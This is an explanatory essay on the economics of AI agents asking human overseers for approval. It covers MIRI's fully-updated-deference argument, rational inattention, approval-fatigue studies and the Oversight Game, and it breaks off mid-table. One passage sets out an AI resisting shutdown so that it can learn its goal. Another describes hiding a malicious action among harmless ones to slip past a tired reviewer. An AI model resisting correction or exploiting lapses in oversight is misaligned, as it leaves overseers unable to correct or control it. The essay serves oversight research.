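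A more impatient decision maker, with a higher r, is keener to finish, so the ask region gets narrower. Inside the region, intensity can still increase, because it depends on rv, and v often falls by a smaller proportion than r rises. In an earlier version, *Wald Revisited* (1998), Moscarini and Smith call this arguably an "anti-folk" result, since impatient learners are usually expected to experiment less. When stopping is worth 0, a higher r lowers intensity at low beliefs and raises it at high ones. The result also depends on the final payoff arriving all at once. If the payoff is a steady stream of benefits, a higher r makes the stream worth less, and intensity falls everywhere.

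The published article contradicts itself about how the thresholds move when r rises. They shift in according to its discussion, but out according to the printed Proposition 5(e). The proof in the appendix shows that "in" is correct. If greater impatience left the region as wide as before, or wider, the more impatient decision maker's problem would be worth more at some beliefs, and this advantage would peak at one of them. Both r and v would be higher there, which in the model makes v more sharply curved. The advantage would then bend upwards at its peak, which is impossible.

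Moscarini and Smith also show that, as impatience disappears, the decision maker returns to Wald's method and gathers information as slowly as possible, provided that inquiry has no fixed running cost. The decision maker moves towards one massive experiment at the start as the cost of information becomes closer to linear in the amount gathered.

### Two reviewers, together or in turn

In that model, evidence arrives as soon as the decision maker requests it, and each piece can guide the next request. Human reviewers take time to reply, so an agent that waits for one answer before sending the next question has to wait a second time. Sending both questions at once avoids the second wait but may waste a reviewer's attention.

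Suppose the deletion agent can ask two independent reviewers, each with an accuracy of 0.8, and a round trip has a delay factor of 0.8, or about four and a half hours. If it asks both at once, it should delete the folder unless both refuse, because one approval and one refusal cancel out and leave its belief at 0.9. Of the good deletions, 96% go ahead, and so do 36% of the bad ones. The value is

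0.8 × (0.9 × 0.96 − 0.1 × 0.36 × 5) − 2c = 0.547 − 2c

The agent could also ask one reviewer and consult the other only after a refusal. This leads to the same decisions, but the deletions that need a second answer happen one round trip later. Those that the first reviewer approves are worth 0.62 before discounting, and those that only the second approves are worth 0.064. The chance of needing the second reviewer is 26%, and her fee also comes a round trip later. The value is therefore

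0.8 × 0.62 + 0.64 × 0.064 − (1 + 0.8 × 0.26)c = 0.537 − 1.208c

Asking both at once is better only if c is below about 0.013.

| Fee for each reviewer | Ask only one | Ask both at once | Ask the second after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.486 | 0.527 | 0.525 |
| 0.05 | 0.446 | 0.447 | 0.477 |
| 0.1 | 0.396 | 0.347 | 0.416 |

At a fee of 0.1, only the last method beats acting immediately, which is worth 0.4. Slower reviewers hardly change the comparison. Asking both reviewers at the same time is never the better choice at a fee above about 0.019, however long the delay, because a long delay also reduces what the second answer can add.

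The agent's belief matters more. At a belief of 0.8, the agent would normally stop, so a second opinion is useful only as a check on an approval. With the same delay, that check isn't worth another round trip. The agent should therefore ask both reviewers at once and require two approvals if the fee is below about 0.026, and otherwise ask only one.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty on a larger scale, since patients' results may take months to arrive. *New Adaptive Designs for Delayed Response Models* (Hardwick, Oehmke and Stout, 2006) points out that a fully sequential trial can take far too long, because researchers must have every earlier result before they can assign the next patient. *A Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Model of Sequential Experimentation with Delayed Response* (Chick, Forster and Pertile, 2017) offers an alternative for a trial that compares a new treatment with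 the standard one in pairs of patients. Researchers first recruit without any results, then recruit while results come in, and finally stop recruiting and wait for the remaining results before they choose a treatment.

Their main rule depends on how far the researchers' initial estimate of the new treatment's benefit is from the break-even point:

- If it is far away in either direction, they should choose a treatment immediately, without a trial.
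- If it is moderately far away, they should run a trial of a fixed size and stop recruiting before any results arrive.
- If it is close, they should keep recruiting as results arrive, and stop when the updated estimate crosses a boundary.

A longer delay makes the sequential design less attractive. In one illustration, results took a year, during which the trial could recruit 1,000 pairs. When Chick and colleagues halved the delay, a fixed-size trial was no longer the best choice in any case. In an application to coronary stents, discounting at just 1% a year ruled out very small trials, because starting any trial postponed the choice by at least a year, and data from a few patients wouldn't justify the wait. For an initial estimate near break-even, the sequential design was worth about $10 million more than the best fixed-size design.

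An agent would be in a similar position if it had to decide whether to apply one clean-up rule to thousands of folders and could send samples to a slow review team. If it was already fairly sure about the rule, it should decide right away or send a single batch. If it was close to indifferent, it should keep sending samples as the answers came back. In the model, the researchers have to wait for all outstanding results before deciding. An agent with several requests pending could sometimes decide sooner. In the stent application, the chance that the late results would reverse the choice was never above 3%.

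### Answers that help with later cases

The agent can also use an answer about one folder to judge the next. Suppose it will encounter many folders of the same kind. They may be mostly junk, in which case 99% of deletions are harmless, or mixed, in which case only 63% are. The agent thinks there is a 75% chance that they are mostly junk, so its probability that any one deletion is harmless is still 0.9. The reviewer is perfect and answers instantly.

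If the fee is 0.6, asking about the first folder isn't worthwhile for that folder alone, because the answer is worth only 0.5. But one time in ten the reviewer will refuse, which would be strong evidence that the folders are mixed. The agent's belief about the next folder would then drop to 0.66, and it would leave that folder alone instead of deleting it at an expected loss of 1.06. Before the agent asks, the one-in-ten chance of avoiding that loss is worth about 0.106. This raises the value of the question to about 0.606, so asking is worthwhile if at least one more folder is coming.

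The agent also asks less often as it learns. If the fee is 0.1, asking about a folder is worthwhile for that folder alone only while the agent's belief is below 0.98. Six approvals in a row raise the belief to just over that limit. If many folders remain, the agent might ask a few more times because it can still learn from the answers, but eventually it should delete folders without asking.

But once the agent stops asking, it no longer receives the refusals that could show it was wrong. After six approvals, there is still a 2% chance that the folders are mixed. In that case, 37% of its later deletions would be harmful, and it would find out only if somebody complained.

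### Fully updated deference

The deletion agent asks less as it learns because each question has a fee. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that learning could also make an advanced AI resist being switched off. The essay criticizes plans to make AI systems defer to people by leaving the systems uncertain about their own goals.

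Suppose an AI thinks that one of three goals is right and that people know which one. It starts to pursue the first, and its programmers try to switch it off. The AI can infer that the first goal is wrong, but it would have to guess between the other two. If it shuts down, people will achieve the right one reasonably well, so shutting down looks like the better choice.

The essay's objection is that the AI could instead avoid being switched off, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal more effectively than they could. By then it would have no reason to defer. An AI that could foresee this would have a reason to resist while it was still uncertain.

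Designers might try to prevent this by making the AI believe that it can't learn the right goal from people. But if people's behaviour contains no information about the right goal, the AI has no reason to think that deferring to them would serve that goal. And if no observation could resolve the AI's uncertainty, it would treat the average of the possible goals as a fixed goal.

None of this would matter if the AI were sure to learn the right goal. But its rule for learning from people could contain a mistake, so that even unlimited evidence would lead it to a goal they don't share. It would then resist any attempt to correct the rule.

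Stuart Russell, whose research centre at Berkeley develops the approach under criticism, replied in an exchange with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell argued that the off-switch game already covers the option to keep observing, because it is another action that the AI can propose. Unless the AI is certain what the human will decide, it does best to let her decide. He saw no problem with continued observation if it is guaranteed to be harmless. He also argued that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. If they ruled out the true goal but allowed for one that was only 0.1% different, he argued, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve alone.

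Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops asking once it no longer expects more evidence to be worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. He believed any learning rule people currently know how to write would leave the AI's average goal far from human values at that point. A perfect rule would produce an AI that did what people wanted, but even that AI wouldn't let them change the rule.

*Astral Codex Ten* doesn't take a side, but suggests that the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct. The folder agent shows how this might happen on a small scale. It considers only two possibilities, that the folders are mostly junk or that they are mixed. Suppose they are junk for most of the year but essential when taxes are due. Six approvals in the summer would persuade the agent that further questions weren't worth the fee. Its reasoning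 would be correct, but its model would not include the true possibility. Russell's reply is convincing if the designers' starting assumptions include something close to the truth. Otherwise, the agent may stop being uncertain before people have had a chance to correct it.

### An agent with a range of beliefs

One way to make an agent more cautious is to give it a range of probabilities instead of a single one and have it judge each option by the probability in the range that is worst for it. Economists call such a decision maker ambiguity-averse. In *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022) study this decision maker in Wald's problem and find that it may gather evidence for too long or stop too soon.

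In their example, the head of a biotech company looks for proof that a drug works. Proof may turn up at any time if the drug works, but never will if it doesn't. Each month without proof makes success less likely, so someone with a single belief searches until that belief falls to a threshold, then abandons the drug.

Suppose the right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, each month of search subtracts 0.1, and proof that a drug works takes a month to find on average, if it does work. Someone with a single estimate of the chance that the drug works should give up when it falls to 10%. An ambiguity-averse head starts with a range from 60% to 80%. At first, the worst case is 60%, where the search is most likely to be futile, so the head plans to give up after 2.6 months without proof. By then, the range has fallen to between 10% and 23%. The head is about to abandon the drug, so the worst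 case is now 23%, where abandoning it is most likely to be a mistake. That justifies about another month of search, although the original plan ruled it out.

A head who foresees this change of mind may try to prevent it. Auster and colleagues show that when the range is wide, such a person may stop at a random time around the point where the worst case switches, typically well before someone with a single belief would stop. A wider range makes both problems worse and the length of the search less predictable. The same pattern appears when evidence arrives gradually instead of in a single breakthrough.

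The worst case switches only because each possibility is good for one decision and bad for the other. In the deletion example, stopping is worth 0 whether or not anybody needs the folder, so the worst case is always that somebody does. An agent with a range from 0.85 to 0.95 would then behave as if its belief were 0.85, and would wait longer for an answer than an agent with a single belief of 0.9. But if keeping an unneeded folder were also harmful, perhaps because it held personal data that should have been erased, the worst case could switch. The agent might then keep asking long after it had planned to decide, or decide abruptly to avoid asking for too long.

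## Why a busy overseer's approval may say nothing

The reviewers considered so far were either right with a fixed probability or automatically more careful when more was at stake. Real people decide how closely to read each request based on what they already expect. If an agent has proposed 50 harmless deletions in a row, its overseer may approve the next one without opening the folder. Her approval then gives the agent no information about that folder.

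### Deciding how much to find out

Economists call this behaviour rational inattention, following work by Christopher Sims in 1998 and 2003. A person first chooses what to find out about and how much to find out, then picks the option that looks best. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, by Matějka and McKay, gives the example of a firm that decides how long to interview job candidates and what to ask them.

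The model measures uncertainty by entropy. If the possible situations have probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ Pₖ ln Pₖ

Entropy is zero when one situation is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Its unit here is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. In the deletion example, the entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.325 nats.

The attention price, λ, is the cost of each nat by which the person expects to reduce her uncertainty. Finding out for certain whether anybody needs the folder therefore costs 0.325λ, and a partial check costs less. Matějka and McKay justify this measure by imagining someone who asks yes-or-no questions at a fixed price each. A single folder takes one question, but a person with many folders can ask whether anybody needs any of the next five. With well-chosen questions, the average approaches 0.47 questions per folder, and 0.47 bits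 equals 0.325 nats.

Suppose an overseer can approve an action of utility U or reject it for 0. If she chooses the best way to spend her attention, Matějka and McKay prove that her chance of approving is

P(approve | U) = P₀e^(U/λ) / (P₀e^(U/λ) + 1 − P₀)

where P₀ is her overall approval rate, averaged over everything the agent might propose. If P₀ is one half, this is the formula for the noisily rational human, with λ in place of β. That happens, for example, when her belief about U is symmetric around zero, so that approving and rejecting look equally good beforehand. Otherwise, the formula favours whichever option she expected to choose.

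This makes a large difference in the deletion example. A noisily rational human with β = 2 approves 62% of good deletions and 8% of bad ones. An inattentive overseer with λ = 2, who knows that 90% of the proposals are good, approves 89% of good deletions and 28% of bad ones. As λ rises, the inattentive overseer ends up approving everything instead of tossing a coin:

| Attention price λ | Approves a good deletion | Approves a bad deletion | Value of her decisions | Cost of her attention |
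|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | under 0.1% | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 94% | 4% | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 89% | 28% | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 89% | 53% | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 98% | 93% | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.40 | 0 |

### The test for approving without looking

The overseer's approval rate is itself part of her choice. A lemma in the same paper shows that the best P₀ is the one that maximizes

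E[λ ln(P₀e^(U/λ) + 1 − P₀)]

This leads to a simple test for when she should approve without looking:

1. As P₀ rises from 0 to 1, the expression traces a curve that bends downwards. If the curve is still rising at P₀ = 1, its highest point is there.
2. The slope at P₀ = 1 is λ(1 − E[e^(−U/λ)]).
3. The overseer should therefore approve everything without looking if E[e^(−U/λ)] ≤ 1.

By the same reasoning, she should reject everything without looking if E[e^(U/λ)] ≤ 1.

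In the deletion example, the test is 0.9e^(−1/λ) + 0.1e^(5/λ) ≤ 1, which holds once λ passes about 5.4. If 98% of the proposals are good, it holds once λ passes about 1.6. For a bell-curve belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the test becomes μ ≥ σ²/(2λ). With a mean of 1, an overseer stops looking when λ reaches 2 if the standard deviation of her belief is 2, and when λ reaches 0.5 if it is 1.

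Because the test is exponential, large losses count much more than in an ordinary average. Suppose one deletion in a thousand caused a loss of 100 instead of 5. The expected value of deleting would fall only from 0.4 to about 0.3, but the difficulty of checking at which the overseer stops looking would rise from 5.4 to about 45. A small risk of disaster can therefore keep her attentive, as long as she knows about the risk and could recognize the disaster if she looked.

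An overseer who has stopped looking approves good and bad actions alike. In the off-switch game, her approval probability π(U) is 1 whatever U is, so Δ, the incentive to wait, is zero for an agent that foresees this. Any fee or delay then makes asking worse than acting. With a fee of 0.1 for the interruption and an hour's wait, asking her about the deletion is worth 0.28, compared with 0.4 for deleting the folder at once.

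The test also depends on how much of the gains and losses the approver bears. As Matějka and McKay point out, multiplying all the payoffs by a number has the same effect as dividing λ by that number. An employee with a λ of 2 who bears only a third of the gains and losses therefore behaves like an owner with a λ of 6. The employee approves every deletion without reading it, although the company would want some checked.

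So far, λ has been constant, which means an overseer gives each request the same attention however many she receives. Sims's 2003 version describes a busy person better, because it assumes she can process only a fixed amount of information. λ then becomes the value of a little more capacity. Suppose she can process 10 nats a day and spreads them evenly over requests like the deletion. She catches 96% of the bad ones when she receives 50 requests a day, about 71% when she receives 120, and about 47% when she receives 280.

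### Better agents, fewer checks

If the agent improves, its overseer has less reason to check its work. With λ fixed at 2, the model gives these results for every thousand proposals:

| Share of proposals that are good | Bad proposals | Proposals approved | Bad deletions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 300 | 10 |
| 80% | 200 | 563 | 19 |
| 90% | 100 | 826 | 28 |
| 95% | 50 | 958 | 33 |
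| 98% | 20 | 1,000 | 20 |

When the agent's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, it makes half as many bad proposals, but more bad deletions go ahead. The overseer is still choosing sensibly, because she gains more from blocking fewer good deletions and spending less effort than she loses from the extra bad ones. Bad deletions remain 3.4% of those she approves until the agent's accuracy reaches 96.6%. Beyond that point she approves everything, so only the agent's accuracy limits the damage.

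*Counting the Bandages* (2026) makes a similar prediction about people who check AI output at work. While the error rate is high enough to justify checking, a better model reduces the time they spend checking but not the rate at which errors escape. If workers stop at the first defect they find, the escape rate rises from 0.60% to 0.84% as the error rate falls from 30% to 2%. The paper predicts a larger benefit from making output easier to verify, for example by including sources or tests. Similarly, in the deletion example, lowering λ from 2 to 1 cuts the share of approved deletions that are bad from 3.4% to 0.4%.

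All of this assumes that the overseer knows how good the agent is. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested a related question in a laboratory experiment: how well people predict an AI model's choices. People made economic choices about risk, patience, generosity and strategy, then predicted what the language model GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf, with a bonus for accuracy. In every problem, their average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to the model's actual choice. People also tended to expect the model to choose as they had, and those with more experience of AI predicted no better.

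The choices had no objectively correct answer, so the experiment doesn't measure how people judge a coding agent. But an overseer who makes the same error will expect too many of an agent's proposals to suit her. If she believes that 98% of the deletions are good when only 90% are, and λ is 2, she approves all of them. Out of every thousand proposals, 100 bad deletions then go ahead instead of 28.

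### Paying for a partial answer

The same mathematics applies if the agent is penalized for using the person's attention and can choose how precise an answer to request. For instance, it could ask the folder's owner whether she recognizes the name, or ask her to go through every file.

A fully revealing answer is worth 0.5 in the deletion example and costs 0.325λ, so the agent should get one only if λ is at most about 1.5. If the agent can choose any partial answer, some answer is worth getting until λ reaches about 5.4. At λ = 2, full certainty would cost 0.65, more than the 0.5 it is worth. The best partial answer costs 0.17 and improves the agent's decisions by 0.26. An agent that follows it still makes 28% of the bad deletions and rejects 11% of the good ones, but removing those errors would cost more than it would save.

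When the overseer has little attention to spare, the best question almost always gets the same answer. At λ = 5, that answer is "go ahead" 97% of the time. The rare "stop" lowers the probability that the deletion is good from 90% to 74%, just enough to change the agent's decision.

These figures are a best case, since real people can't give answers with exactly the errors an agent would choose. The limit of 5.4 also leaves out any fixed penalty for interrupting someone. At λ = 2, the net gain from the best partial answer is only 0.09, so a penalty of 0.1 would make asking worse than not asking.

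### Objections to entropy as a cost

Entropy makes these calculations easy, but *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) notes that several papers find it a poor measure of effort in some settings because it ignores how similar two situations are. Suppose a deletion is harmless if nobody has opened the folder for a year and harmful otherwise. Under the entropy measure, telling 364 days from 366 takes no more effort than telling ten days from a thousand, because only the payoffs affect the overseer's choice.

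Zhang (2026), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, reviews evidence on whether behaviour fits information costs based on entropy. Such costs imply that merging situations with the same payoffs should leave behaviour unchanged. But in a perceptual task, the economists Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh found that people could distinguish stimuli far apart better than stimuli close together, even when the payoffs were the same.

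Economists have proposed several other cost functions:

- Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford charge only for distinguishing neighbouring situations. On a continuous scale, this leads to a cost based on Fisher information, which measures how sharply a person's responses change from one point to the next. Zhang shows that, if all points on the scale are equally likely beforehand and approval becomes steadily more attractive along it, the chance of approval follows an S-shaped curve. Higher stakes make the curve steeper.
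- Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz add up a separate cost for each pair of situations, with a larger weight on pairs that are harder to tell apart.
- *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) uses a measure called the information radius, which controls how strongly a person's attention responds to incentives.

Similarity plays no part in the deletion example, because the folder is either needed or not. A more relevant problem is that entropy lowers the cost of a full check as the agent's record improves, because less uncertainty remains. A full check that costs 0.3 when 90% of deletions are good costs only about 0.09 when 98% are. But reading through a folder takes the same effort whatever the agent's record. If the cost stays at 0.3 and the overseer must choose between a full check and none, she should stop checking once the agent is right 94% of the time.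 With entropy costs, a full check would remain worthwhile up to about 98.8%. Entropy may therefore understate how quickly a good record discourages checking.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches a similar result without using entropy. In its model, a worker decides whether to do a task herself or give it to an AI, and how much effort to put into checking the AI's work. Each extra unit of effort catches fewer additional errors than the one before and is at least as burdensome. A worker who has delegated a task should skip the check if the burden of even the first unit of effort outweighs the loss it is expected to prevent. A lower error rate can therefore lead her to stop checking, as in the deletion example.

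In the model, a small difference in a worker's ability can also move her abruptly from doing the whole task herself to delegating it without any check. This can be bad for her employer, who usually loses more from a failure than she does. Huang and colleagues find that a more capable AI can even lead to worse results, because workers who are poor at checking delegate tasks they would have done better themselves.

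One illustration of the model uses 38 cases from a single clinician who read chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases. With an AI's help, that fell to 39.5%, close to the AI's own rate of 36.8%, while the time per case fell by about a third. By the model's estimate, the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. The example shows how to estimate the model's quantities from data, but it doesn't test whether clinicians behave as the model predicts.

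### How carefully people check agents

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve nearly every request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. The earlier article also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. These figures alone don't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were safe.

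An experiment described in the later article gives stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

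The testers had little reason to be careful, since their own files were never at risk. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most of its product's permission prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But some evidence from real use is consistent with the test results. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. A language model graded the harm, and users who choose manual approval may differ from those who don't.

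In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as accessing the internet or running destructive commands. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who review code carefully evidently don't apply the same care to every action an agent asks them to approve.

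Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, as rational inattention predicts if they had more confidence in the agents. Other results fit the theory less well. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action, although the theory predicts more care when the stakes are higher. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to approve actions without close review (70% compared with 43%), and this difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. All the answers were self-reported, so these differences may partly reflect who was willing to admit to careless approval.

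Some of the inattention comes from requests that are hard to understand, which in the model means a high λ. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

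Showing an overseer more detail doesn't necessarily help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who read a long record of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A shorter record of the right details might lower λ more than a complete one.

### Tired or confident?

The rate in Anthropic's experiment may have fallen from 17% to 5% because the testers became tired, which would raise λ, or because they became more confident in the agent after seeing only harmless prompts. After n harmless requests and no harmful ones, a standard estimate of the chance that the next is harmless is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after 8 requests and 98% after 50. A fully alert overseer with λ = 2 would stop looking after 28 requests.

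Other evidence suggests that confidence is at least part of the explanation. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its permission requests, so they do push back when they see a reason to. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy also reported that between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

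In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible test in two, and contained a defect that the visible tests missed in the other two. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts.

Participants caught half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This would make sense if people's attention depends on their latest impression of the agent. But the groups were small, and overall, a visible failure earlier in the session made no difference to how many hidden defects people caught.

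Participants in the study also misjudged how likely they were to be wrong, an error that rational inattention leaves out. A rationally inattentive person knows how little she has checked and how likely she is to be wrong. But in 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were about as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

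If fatigue is the main cause, sending a person more requests can make the system less safe. Turan (2026) simulates this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 actions that a coding agent might take. A guard program scores the risk of each action and sends those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. She is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, then her reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

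| Reviews before she tires | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit a reviewer like this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the guard is cautious and the reviewer tires after 25 reviews, an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions has a 40% chance of success.

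Turan stresses that these results follow from the assumed pattern of fatigue, which nobody has yet measured in people who review agents. Extra requests would never make a rationally inattentive overseer worse off if she could recognize and ignore the unimportant ones without effort. The two models therefore predict different amounts of harm from many routine requests, and which prediction is right depends on whether she can tell which requests are routine before she reads them.

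The simulation also assumes that everyone agrees on which actions are dangerous. Turan labelled the actions himself. When he had a language model judge them in the role of three different reviewers, the reviewers' agreement was only 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rejection may therefore depend as much on the reviewer's tolerance for risk as on the action.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that oversight can suffer for longer than one tiring day. Their position paper draws on decades of automation research, including the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that operators lose the skills they need to step in as machines take over more of their work. People who rarely write code themselves may find it harder to judge an agent's code, so λ would rise over months or years. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that agents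 may learn from careless approvals, because developers often train AI systems on human feedback. The paper presents no new measurements, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from people's own accounts.

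## What the act of asking tells the human

The person's best choice depends on what she expects the agent to do, and vice versa. Looking at a folder before approving its deletion is worth her time only if the agent asks about actions it is unsure of, and asking is worthwhile only if she is likely to look.

### How both sides can give up

Suppose the deletion agent decides whether to act or ask at the same moment as the person decides whether to trust it or check. A question costs 0.1. Being ready to check also costs 0.1, even if no question comes, and a check is perfect and instant. The two sides share these payoffs:

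| | She trusts | She checks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The agent asks | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Asking and checking gives the best result. But if she always trusts the agent, asking only lowers the payoff, and if the agent never asks, she gains nothing by being ready to check. Acting and trusting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. Asking and checking is another. The agent should ask only if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that she will check, and she should check only if she thinks the agent is more than 20% likely to ask. If both expect less than that, they keep acting and trusting for a payoff of 0.4, although both would prefer the 0.7 from asking and checking.

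This resembles the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each settle for less food alone. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) notes that large evolving populations tend to converge on the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if the other one pays more. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium a player would choose if its partner were equally likely to do either thing. Coordination is easier in the deletion game because the two sides share every payoff. If their costs are equal, asking and checking is the risk-dominant equilibrium whenever it is the better one. Two sides with no prior expectations should therefore reach it, but they may not if the agent already expects the human not to check and the human expects the agent not to ask.

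### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, extends this choice to a task with many steps. A trained agent, whose behaviour is now fixed, proposes an action at each step. A separate control layer decides whether to act on the proposal or ask, while the human decides whether to trust or oversee. The four combinations lead to these outcomes:

| | The human trusts | The human oversees |
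|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| The agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can allow it, replace it or shut the agent down |

The human can't override an agent that doesn't ask, however closely she watches it. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent situations where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible, and to study what would lead an agent to ask voluntarily.

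Their results mostly concern potential games. In a potential game, when one player alone changes its behaviour, a single score, called the potential, rises or falls by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Players who each improve their own payoff therefore also raise the potential, and if they learn independently in small steps, they end up at or near a Nash equilibrium, though it may be the worse of two. In the simplest potential game, both players receive the same payoff, as in the deletion table.

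### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem says that if the agent gains by switching from asking to acting in some situation, the human doesn't lose. In a potential game, each player's payoff is the potential plus a private part that depends only on the other player's behaviour. The proof uses this fact:

1. The agent switches from asking to acting while the human's behaviour stays the same. The agent's private part doesn't change, so the potential rises by whatever the agent gains.
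2. The human's payoff changes by the same amount, plus any change in her private part.
3. If her private part doesn't fall, she can't lose.

Step 3 relies on the paper's ask-burden assumption. The introduction describes this as asking being a burden on the agent, but the formal condition is about the human. The private part of her payoff must not fall when the agent stops asking, so being asked can't give her a benefit that the potential leaves out.

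Suppose she does get such a benefit, worth 0.3, because the questions help her remember where her files are. If she always approves, the agent gains 0.1 when it stops asking. She shares that gain but loses the 0.3, so she is worse off by 0.2. The theorem can also fail if the game has no potential function. An agent that earns 1 for every completed deletion, good or bad, does better by acting than by asking someone who checks. If it acts, her payoff falls from 0.7 to 0.3.

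Even when both assumptions hold, the theorem treats the human's behaviour as fixed. If she always trusts the agent, switching from asking to acting raises the shared payoff from 0.3 to 0.4, as the theorem guarantees. But it also moves the two sides further from the combination of choices that would have given them 0.7.

Overman and Bayati prove weaker results for games that only roughly meet the conditions. If the two players' total payoffs never differ by more than δ (not the delay factor here), a change that raises the agent's payoff by more than 2δ also benefits the human. If instead their rewards differ only by private amounts of up to κ per step, a change that benefits the agent can reduce the human's total by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor per step. This bound can be very loose, allowing a loss of 200 when γ is 0.99 and κ is 0.5.

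The second theorem applies when both players share a reward that subtracts a penalty for each unsafe action, each question and each time the human oversees. It assumes that some pair of strategies is completely safe. The safe pair with the lowest oversight penalty is then an equilibrium, provided that each player considers only changes that keep the pair safe. The designers must also correctly list which actions are unsafe in each situation.

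Without the restriction to safe changes, never asking and never overseeing is also an equilibrium, however large the penalty. Neither player alone can prevent an unsafe action, so trying would only leave that player worse off. The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists but not that the players will reach it.

Another result replaces the restriction with a penalty large enough to make the best pair of strategies safe. It assumes that every unsafe pair leads to a violation with at least some fixed probability. The proof also counts late violations at full weight, although the game discounts later rewards. So if the danger comes late in a task, the penalty may have to be larger than the paper's formula suggests.

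### Learning when to ask

In the first experiment, Overman and Bayati trained an agent to reach a goal along dirt paths on a 10-by-12 grid, then put lava in three places on those paths. On its own, the agent walked through all three. They then trained the control layer and a simulated human, who could recognize lava but didn't know the way to the goal. When the agent asked and the human oversaw, the human picked a safe move at random. The penalty was 50 for stepping into lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing.

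The violation rate fell from about 15% early in training to zero, while the share of steps at which each player intervened fell from about 50% to 28.2%. In another version, each player was penalized only for its own interventions, and the penalty for overseeing was ten times the penalty for asking. The agent then asked at about 40% of steps and the human oversaw about 32%, still without violations.

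The second experiment used 144 office and household tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark of risky jobs for AI assistants. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the agent and the human, and each learned separately from the shared reward. In one task, a user asks the assistant to give smart-lock access to everyone invited to tonight's party. The assistant can easily go wrong when it works out who was invited and when it decides how long their access should last. Either mistake subtracts 40 from the reward, while completing the task adds 30. Asking and overseeing each subtract 3.

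| Strategy in the smart-lock task | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Never ask | −32 |
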